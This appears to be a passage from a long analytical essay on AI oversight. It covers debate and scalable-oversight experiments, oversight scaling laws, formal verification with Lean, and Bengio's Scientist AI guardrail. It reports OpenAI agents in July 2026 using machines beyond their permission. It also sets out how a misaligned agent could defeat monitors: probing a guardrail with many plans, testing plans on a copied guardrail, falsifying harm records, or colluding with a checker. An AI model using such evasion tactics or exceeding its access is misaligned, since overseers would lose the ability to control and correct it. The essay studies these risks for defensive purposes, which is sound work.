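One reader of Alexander's review suggested that it would happen first at trading firms, whose programs already keep learning from markets while trading in them. These programs could start to take account of their own effects and of each other. Another reader, a doctoral student studying the question, answered that a system doesn't start wanting to influence the world just because it can and gets feedback when it does, and that developers can build systems that care only about the immediate result. He thought people should take seriously the possibility of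 it happening by accident, but as a hypothesis.

Companies already make AI agents deliberately, selling the same models as chat assistants and as agents, so nobody has to assemble hundreds of services first. People could still prevent such an agent from being given an open-ended goal and a lot of access. Drexler counts agents that set out to make as much money as possible among the hardest problems.

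### Would defenders prepare in time?

Drexler describes the preparation as "unopposed" because it happens before an AGI exists to resist it. But other people could oppose it. He writes elsewhere in the report that automated research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next one, especially if the leader kept its best tools to itself. The leader's supercapabilities would then be superpowers, because its rivals would have no comparable services to defend themselves with.

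The gap would also change the incentives. Drexler's claim that AGI offers no compelling value is about useful work. To somebody who wants to seize power, a fast agent is most valuable before everyone else has built their defences, so the claim is weakest when he most needs it to hold. For example, a government that discovered a much cheaper way to run AI might keep it secret and act while it was ahead, or fear that a rival was about to do the same.

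The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents were a small test of whether having equally capable AI is enough to hold an AI in check. OpenAI had access to the same models as those agents, and to as many copies as it could afford to run. This didn't protect it, because it hadn't yet turned that capability into a defence against its own agents. Drexler could fairly answer that he was describing a well-prepared world, which this wasn't. But his claim that hostile superintelligent agents *need not* threaten the world's stability is little evidence about whether they will.

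The incidents support him in another way. He expects small failures to come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, and he expects developers to study those failures. OpenAI's tighter restrictions afterwards fit that pattern. Developers can learn this way only while the failures stay small enough to survive and the AI isn't hiding the ones they could learn most from.

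### How the model compares with AI in 2026

AI research is being automated roughly as Drexler predicted, one task at a time inside ordinary companies, rather than by a single program rewriting itself in private. But he thought general-purpose agents had no natural role in the process and would only be among its products. At OpenAI, agents already put in more working days than people do. The improvement is still spread across a whole organisation, as he said it would be, but that organisation increasingly consists of agents.

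The finished products also have parts other than the main model. A coding assistant may combine a model with a search tool, a set of tests, a second model that reviews the code and a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour. Drexler now calls such arrangements "open agencies", in which task-focused systems divide the work in a way that people can see and adjust. AI code reviewers and Anthropic's automated monitors do the sort of job he wanted critics to do. Often, though, all the parts rely on only a few general models. If the same model writes and reviews the code, the system lacks the diversity that was meant to prevent collusion, even though the work is divided.

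The larger change is that defenders may have much less of a head start. In 2019 it was reasonable to imagine that the world would have superhuman services for years before it had general agents, and that people could use those services to prepare. When the service and the agent are the same model, that period can shrink to the time it takes to write a short program. Defenders could still get a lead if developers gave each new model to the people who secure software and power grids before letting anyone run it as an agent. A few months might be enough to repair many of the flaws the model finds.

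The engineers can't get even that much help with the new AI itself. Until they approve it, their best assistants are from the previous generation, so a weaker system would have to judge a stronger one.

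## Can a weaker checker verify the work of a more capable AI?

A weaker judge may be able to verify a more capable AI's work, because people often check work they could never have done. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors by hand was extremely hard, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes. If an AI's work were always this much easier to check than to do, people wouldn't have to match an AGI in general capability to be safe from it, and the argument from the equal-use thesis would lose its parity premise.

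### Proofs that nobody could have found

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Somebody writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal notation, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The core program couldn't find a difficult proof itself. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an author gains nothing by being persuasive.

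On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families because some are alternative proofs or consequences of the same result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science, and a solution to a problem from the 1940s. Mathematicians usually need months or years to confirm results like these by reading them.

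Lean can do much of the checking for results that have a formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen more. Lean rejects any proof that depends on a wrong sign, which a tired reader can easily miss.

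This is a very large gap between author and checker. But Lean only checks that the conclusion follows from the premises, so someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem states the intended claim. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, since those can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook can turn into a different claim. A theorem can also be true only because its premises contradict each other. For example, any claim is true of every number that is both even and odd, because there are no such numbers. In a real theorem, the contradiction might be hidden in two pages of definitions.

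A person has to read those definitions, though they are usually much shorter than the proof. It also matters who wrote them, because an honest model might make a mistake in the translation, and a misaligned one would have a chance to prove something slightly different from what people asked for. The model that found the ten earlier results OpenAI released in August also formalised them, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

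Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. Scientific American reported complaints from experts that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. That's mostly a problem for mathematicians, but it shows that expert review ordinarily covers much more than whether each step is valid.

### Could the engineers ask for a proof of safety?

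If a simple program can check a superhuman mathematician's proofs, the engineers might ask for a proof that their new AI will never harm anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no program could determine, for every possible AI, whether it will harm anyone.

No program can read every other program and always determine correctly whether running it would hurt people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T eventually finishes or runs forever. We would write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program is dangerous only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict would settle the question. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every T.

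The proof is sound, but it has very little to do with superintelligence. The same argument shows that no program can tell, for every piece of software, whether it will ever print the letter A. A superintelligent checker would fail in the same way as a weaker one, so the proof doesn't support the parity premise.

It also doesn't rule out checking one particular system. Harm has to give a correct answer for every program. A real checker could answer "don't know", and the engineers could refuse to run anything it doesn't approve. They could also require developers to write programs in a restricted form, for example with a fixed limit on how many times each loop repeats, so that every program is certain to finish. But they would then turn away a lot of safe and useful software. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs on the open internet is very far from such a restricted form.

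The harder problem is specifying what the proof should prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. An untrusted AI can write the proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on this, and also points out that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible.

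For software that controls an insulin pump, the model describes how a dose changes the patient's blood sugar, the specification sets a minimum level, and the proof shows that the software never chooses a dose that would take blood sugar below it. If the model leaves out the effect of alcohol, a patient who has been drinking may end up in hospital even though the proof is valid.

Andrew Dickson makes the general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that the AI threats people worry about most involve human bodies and whole societies, which nobody can model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure their starting state accurately enough to use such a model anyway. Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that the model can be incomplete if it deliberately overstates the danger or gives an upper limit on the chance of harm.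 (Bengio's proposed guardrail would estimate that chance instead of proving a limit.) Supporters can also concentrate on things that people understand in detail, such as chips and code.

That answer works fairly well for a claim like "this program can't send data except through this one channel", and a proof of that would be worth having. It works badly for social harm, such as when engineers want a guarantee that the new AI will never mislead a regulator. If the specification forbids false sentences, the AI can still mislead by carefully selecting true ones. If it forbids changing the regulator's mind, it forbids all useful advice. Nobody has written a specification that distinguishes misleading a regulator from giving useful advice, and Lean would accept a proof about either of the flawed versions.

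### Two AIs argue and a person judges

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people or weaker AIs judge the work of more capable ones. One of the best-known, debate, is for questions that nobody can put into formal notation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to argue against each other in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

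In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them can't say anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge might not have known about the passport or the express service at the start, but each debater had a reason to bring up whichever fact helped their case.

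The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a beginner can't tell whether a professional's move was good but can watch two professionals play the rest of the game and count the score at the end.

The method proposed in "AI Safety via Debate" depends on the paper's central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper doesn't claim to have proved this about people. It proves a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program limited to calculations that take polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. On its own, this judge can solve only the easy problems in the class P. If one AI gives it answers to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions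 are easy to verify, such as factoring. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it for enough rounds, it can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 37,607,912,019 primes below a trillion, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can therefore catch an error in a count it couldn't have made itself, using about 40 additions and one simple test.

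Irving and colleagues call results like this only analogies. The theorem assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, however much calculation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake at the end. In a small experiment, two debaters argued over a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels to a simple program that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like, and few facts in a debate about an AI design are as certain.

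### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people acted as the debaters and argued about physics problems. The researchers fixed several kinds of cheating by changing the rules. For example, to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of an earlier statement, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater who made it. But even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often make a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could locate.

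They illustrate it with factoring. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number has no factors below some value X, and none above it. Bob knows from the test that one of her two claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and that could be beyond any computer. Splitting the range again doesn't help. This debate is almost the same as the one about counting primes, except that Bob no longer knows which half is wrong.

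Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more that they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that honest arguments often looked the same, since they were also long and one bad step could ruin them. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps at random will find the flaw only 2% of the time. If an argument of that length can reach a false conclusion only when it has at least 100 flaws, the same 20 checks will expose a false one about 88% of the time.

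They also point out that an expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The engineers' best AI assistant might have learned from thousands of examples that a certain kind of design goes wrong, but have only that experience to offer in a debate.

Researchers have since found two partial answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a version of debate that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the shortcut that made debate attractive.

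The other answer, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps the shortcut and changes Bob's job. Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then has to choose an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They argue about that claim in the same way, and a person judges the last claim.

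Suppose Alice makes an argument with ten claims, one of which is false, and she doesn't know which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth, and if she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, so she gets almost nothing for an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

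An honest Alice must also be able to win, which she can do only if her argument is stable. Let ε be the largest chance of error in any one of her claims. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors overturn its conclusion is never more than ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because if each has a one-in-ten chance of error, at least one could be wrong every time.

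The difference between 4 and 10 has a large effect because Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1 in 4,000 for the drug and 1 in a million for the ten claims. It would be very hard to train an AI on a reward that small. When an honest argument is unstable, the judge rejects it. This is the safer way to fail, but the engineers would learn nothing from it, and many good technical arguments depend on every step.

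The guarantee also requires Bob to have roughly the same abilities as Alice, so it would not hold if Alice were the new AI and Bob were the engineers' older assistant. So debate allows the judge to be much weaker than the AI it is judging, but requires something close to the parity premise for the critic. The obvious critic is a copy of the new AI, but using one brings back the risk of collusion that Drexler wanted to prevent by design.

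An earlier version of this paper had a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the mistake and fixed the definition of stability.

### Does debate help real judges?

These results assume that the judge gets the last, simple question right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary people do, in experiments with 507 human judges. The debates covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and one had to defend a false statement. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

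Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the judges instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, their accuracy didn't improve, so the second debater seems to help. But each judge was choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have been right half the time. A weighted vote among a group of judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it was still wrong about a third of the time.

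AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges discuss the answer, correct minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect minorities did. On panels of different models, incorrect minorities switched more often, which gives some support to Drexler's view that critics should differ from one another.

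Earlier studies had mostly found that debate helps when the debaters can see evidence hidden from the judge, and helps much less when everyone can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined the second situation. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In half of the comparison, a critic as strong as the solver also gave its opinion. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

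| Task | Solver | Problems it solves alone | Judge | Problems it solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 74% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 68% | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
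| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

The critic helped despite a large gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but with a critic it became much better at judging a model that could solve five in eight. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs with no gain, the judge mostly treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and checked less than it had without a critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further argument added nothing measurable.

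Five pairs of models is a small sample, as they acknowledge, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The bigger limitation for safety is that the solvers were trying to be right, so none of their wrong answers were chosen to get past a critic.

AI companies don't seem to depend on these oversight methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading company using them in production.

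### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

Most of these experiments test whether a method helps, but don't measure how quickly it stops working as the stronger side improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it.

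They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about one match in eleven. Each model had one rating for overseeing and another for evading in each game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They drew lines through the results to see how much the overseeing and evading ratings changed with general ability. From those lines, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 points above it in general ability.

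| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour that someone has added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite Debate as having the highest success rate, but at this capability gap the judge is barely better than guessing. A judge who flips a coin succeeds 50% of the time in Debate, while an overseer that guessed in the other games would almost never win.

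The lines themselves are more mixed. In Mafia, extra general ability helped the overseers more than it helped the killer. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, but even when the strongest attackers faced the weakest overseers, the attackers' win rate rarely exceeded 50%.

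The estimates in the table already assume that the overseers work in a chain. The idea is that a trusted AI checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted AI that checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the last AI is 800 general points above the first overseer, and that when the two sides are equally capable, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game. If a point of general ability is worth one point in the game to both sides, the formula gives these results:

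| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, but it would work only about 1% of the time. Engels and colleagues find more generally that chains help when the game favours the overseer at equal strength and do little otherwise. In all four games, the success rate fell as the last AI got stronger.

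The model assumes, in the chain's favor, that an AI that has passed its check is completely trustworthy from then on, and that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. But an AI that slipped past its overseer would be in charge of checking its successor.

Even a fairly reliable chain of checkers has to work again for each new generation of AI. If each generation brings a 10% chance of humans permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every six months, the chance that humans are still in control falls to 50% in a little over three years.

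The exact percentages don't deserve much weight because the games were simple, the models were only following instructions to misbehave, and votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect how pleasant an answer is to read. The overseers also couldn't look inside their opponent, and they had no special tools or extended time to think.

The advice Engels and colleagues draw from the games is more useful than the figures. They recommend choosing forms of oversight where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the other side does. Checking a Lean proof is an extreme case, since no amount of intelligence will get a false step past a checker that works correctly. The engineers can't check the safety of the whole design this way, but they may be able to check parts of it, such as whether the new system could send data out of the building. That would leave fewer questions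 where they have to rely on being as clever as the AI.

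## Can a non-agentic AI block an agent's harmful actions?

Engineers could still stop a dangerous AI after the decision about its design. They could run it behind a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action the AI proposes and can block it. The guardrail has to be clever enough to foresee harm, and if it is an AI with goals, it may need guarding too. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, hopes to solve this by using an AI without goals as the guardrail.

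Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call their proposal Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

### How a Scientist AI would check an action

An agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of affecting the world. Bengio and colleagues want a system that is very intelligent but has as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

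Chatbots learn largely by imitating human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. A Scientist AI would instead treat the same text as evidence about the people who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The system would record as fact only that the society made this claim, and would separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

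To use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, people would give it safety rules in ordinary language. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of the rules and estimates the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. If that chance is above a threshold, it blocks the action, and the operators can turn to a simpler AI or decide for themselves. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from withholding it. This is an improvement because blocking can also do harm, for example if it stops a hospital's AI from switching off a faulty pump.

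### Listening to the most worrying theory

Even a completely honest guardrail can believe the wrong theory about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee in which one member has the right theory but nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if that member is outvoted. Always heeding the gloomiest member would never underestimate the danger, but one crank could veto everything. They therefore consider how well each theory has explained past observations, using Bayes' rule:

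P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(z₁) × P_τ(z₂) × … × P_τ(zₙ)

Here τ is a theory, D is the set of observations z₁ to zₙ, and P(τ) is the theory's prior, its probability before any observations. Each P_τ(z) is the probability of observation z under the theory. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives each theory's posterior, its probability given the observations.

Suppose the new AI asks to install a software update. Theory A has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001. Theory B has a posterior of 0.1 and holds that updates like this often open a security hole, so it predicts harm with probability 0.5. The average risk is

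0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

A more cautious rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction without weighting it by the posterior. The products are 0.0009 for A and 0.05 for B, so the rule uses B's prediction of 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true risk is no higher than the figure this rule gives. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the observations are independent and come from the same source. It doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so operators couldn't tell whether they had enough.

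An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations aren't independent. A second result doesn't require them to be. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it kept.

| Rule | Risk it uses for the update | Allowed if the limit is 10%? |
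|---|---|---|
| Average of all theories | 0.051 | Yes |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.5 | No |
| Worst theory kept, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| Worst theory kept, α = 0.2 | 0.001 | Yes |

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the rule's figure, for any action at any time. This guarantee is strong but requires a very small α. If the guardrail starts with 1,000 equally likely theories and the engineers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being right could block an action.

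That much caution makes an AI less useful. Suppose each update brings a benefit of 1 and each harm a loss of 10. At the average risk, allowing an update has an expected gain of about 0.49, but the cautious rules block it because theory B predicts an expected loss of 4. If theory A is true, each blocked update means missing an expected gain of 0.99.

Blocking can also prevent the guardrail from learning that it was too cautious. Ten harmless updates would cut B's posterior from 0.1 to about 0.0001, but a guardrail that blocks every update never gets that evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. This might work for software updates, but nobody can demonstrate ten safe launches of a new kind of AGI.

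### The exploding slot machine

They tested these rules on a game in which a program repeatedly chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. Each arm has some mixture of ten features, and the program has to learn from its rewards which features pay. There are 1,024 possible answers, all equally likely at the start. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a certain limit and the machine explodes. The best-paying arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable choices may be.

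Over 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail that averaged the theories prevented every explosion when its risk threshold was strict, but allowed many when the threshold was loose. The rule with α had few explosions when α was close to 0, but it blocked almost every action and so earned very little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging, and sometimes worse on both safety and reward.

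With 1,024 equally likely answers, the guarantee ensures nothing unless α is below about 0.001, so the settings that let the program earn a lot probably had no meaningful guarantee.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion, and keeping the total below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per turn. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far lower threshold, or a guardrail that tracks the total risk.

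A computer can also check 1,024 theories one by one, but it can't do this for theories about the real world. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to approximate the posteriors and find the most worrying theory. They list the errors this would introduce as an unsolved problem.

### Does the agent's greater ability defeat the guardrail?

A Scientist AI is a tool, so by the equal-use thesis a more capable agent could get at least as much from its predictions as the engineers could. But that skill wouldn't give the agent permission to act. The guardrail doesn't have to plan better than the agent, and it can refuse any plan whose effects it can't predict. Similarly, an AGI could draft the judge's order but not sign it.

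If the agent is much more capable, though, the guardrail won't understand many of its best plans. Refusing them all limits the agent to plans the guardrail can understand, which wastes much of the ability people built it for. Bengio's answer is to make the guardrail more capable. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him saying that it must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. The low success rates of weaker overseers in experiments support him. But this brings back the parity premise, except that the guardrail, rather than people, must match the AGI.

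A misaligned agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 unrelated harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With only 20 attempts, the chance is 2%. Operators would need to limit the number of attempts and treat a run of refusals as a warning. They would also need to keep copies of the guardrail away from the agent, which could otherwise test plans on a copy until one passed.

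A predictor as capable as an AGI would also be dangerous if stolen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that running it in a loop could turn it into an agent, and a stolen copy would have no guardrail.

### Could the predictor become an agent by itself?

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence the world. Suppose depositors trust its forecasts about their bank. A forecast that the bank will fail would lead them to withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas the bank would survive if the system predicted that it would. Either forecast would be accurate, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. Rewarding a system for long-term accuracy might even lead it to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

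As defences, the 2025 proposal would train the Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and give it no reward for anything that happens after it answers. The AI would keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan harder to carry out. People could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that it couldn't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

Its prior would also favour short theories, so adding ten bits of hidden instructions to a theory would make it 1,024 times less likely. But that penalty applies to the theories the system considers, not to the neural network doing the calculations, which might still develop goals of its own.

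The 2026 paper deals with the network more directly. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its behaviour behind the guardrail would make serious harm too likely, and they prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper gives no measured values for R or C.

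They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need either many false reports of safety that fit together or a few enormous errors, and a randomly chosen predictor would almost never produce either. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but the proof assumes this limit on C.

The main dispute is whether learning to predict the world well could make goal-directed networks more common by accident. One hidden goal could produce all the false reports, so the number required offers little reassurance if training favours such goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that this pattern of false reports would still be rare and would lower the predictor's training score. Their design also produces explanations in words, which auditors could search for signs of a goal. They accept that a network might contain beliefs that never appear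 in those explanations.

Honest mistakes are outside the proof altogether, though one could be enough for a disaster.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals. The safety case published in July supports a narrower claim, because it depends on conditions that nobody has yet shown a real system to meet.

### What counts as harm?

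A guardrail can only block harms that its rules cover. In the earlier example, the rule forbids misleading a regulator. A report of carefully selected truths breaks that rule under some plausible interpretations but not others, so the Scientist AI would block it. This approach handles ambiguity well, but it also blocks more innocent reports, and it can't block a harm that no plausible interpretation of the rules covers.

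The 2024 paper allows a system to learn what harm is from records of past cases, so nobody has to write a complete definition. However, as long as the records are accurate, a theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm fit them equally well. An agent that falsified the records could do damage and leave evidence that favoured the wrong theory, the one about recorded harm.

Bengio and colleagues answer that with a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories for as long as the records stayed accurate. The theory about real harm could count tampering as harmful, and the guardrail would then block the first attempt to tamper. It has to block that attempt, because if the tampering succeeds, the guardrail may then be learning from false records.

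### Can the agent get round the check?

None of this helps if the agent can get into machines that nobody meant it to use, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A guardrail that reviews proposed commands can't stop commands sent from a machine it doesn't monitor, so operators need secure computers even if the predictor is honest.

An agent could also attack the guardrail through the questions the guardrail receives. If a question assumes something impossible, the rules of probability don't determine an answer, and the guardrail might call a dangerous action safe. The 2025 proposal is to reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover text designed to fool the predictor or the safety of agents built on top of it.

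Bengio and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that a Scientist AI's safety guarantee might fail if the agent hides its goals, and that stronger assurance would probably need limits on how developers build the agent. They suggest starting with an agent made from a Scientist AI. Companies would then have to replace their current agents as well as add a guardrail, which is much harder to ask of them.

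### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. The Logic reports that its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. That matches the short-term part of the 2025 plan, which is to adapt existing language models. The long-term part is to train a Scientist AI from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people might already have absorbed their drives.

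Most of what LawZero has published is theory. The July safety case sets requirements for turning text into claims and facts but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

LawZero's research page lists one set of experiments. Researchers disturbed the internal calculations of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models often answered perfectly. This could matter for safety if models can use such signals to tell when they are in training, but the experiments didn't test a guardrail. The page lists no measurements of how many harmful or harmless actions a Scientist AI blocks.

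### Rules that already work

Better evidence supports a simpler kind of guardrail, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules written in ordinary software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied these rules for agents with limited jobs, such as handling airline bookings. One rule forbids cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken. An agent may ignore this rule if it appears only in the agent's instructions, but if the booking software enforces it, the cancellation fails however clever the agent is, provided the agent can't alter the software.

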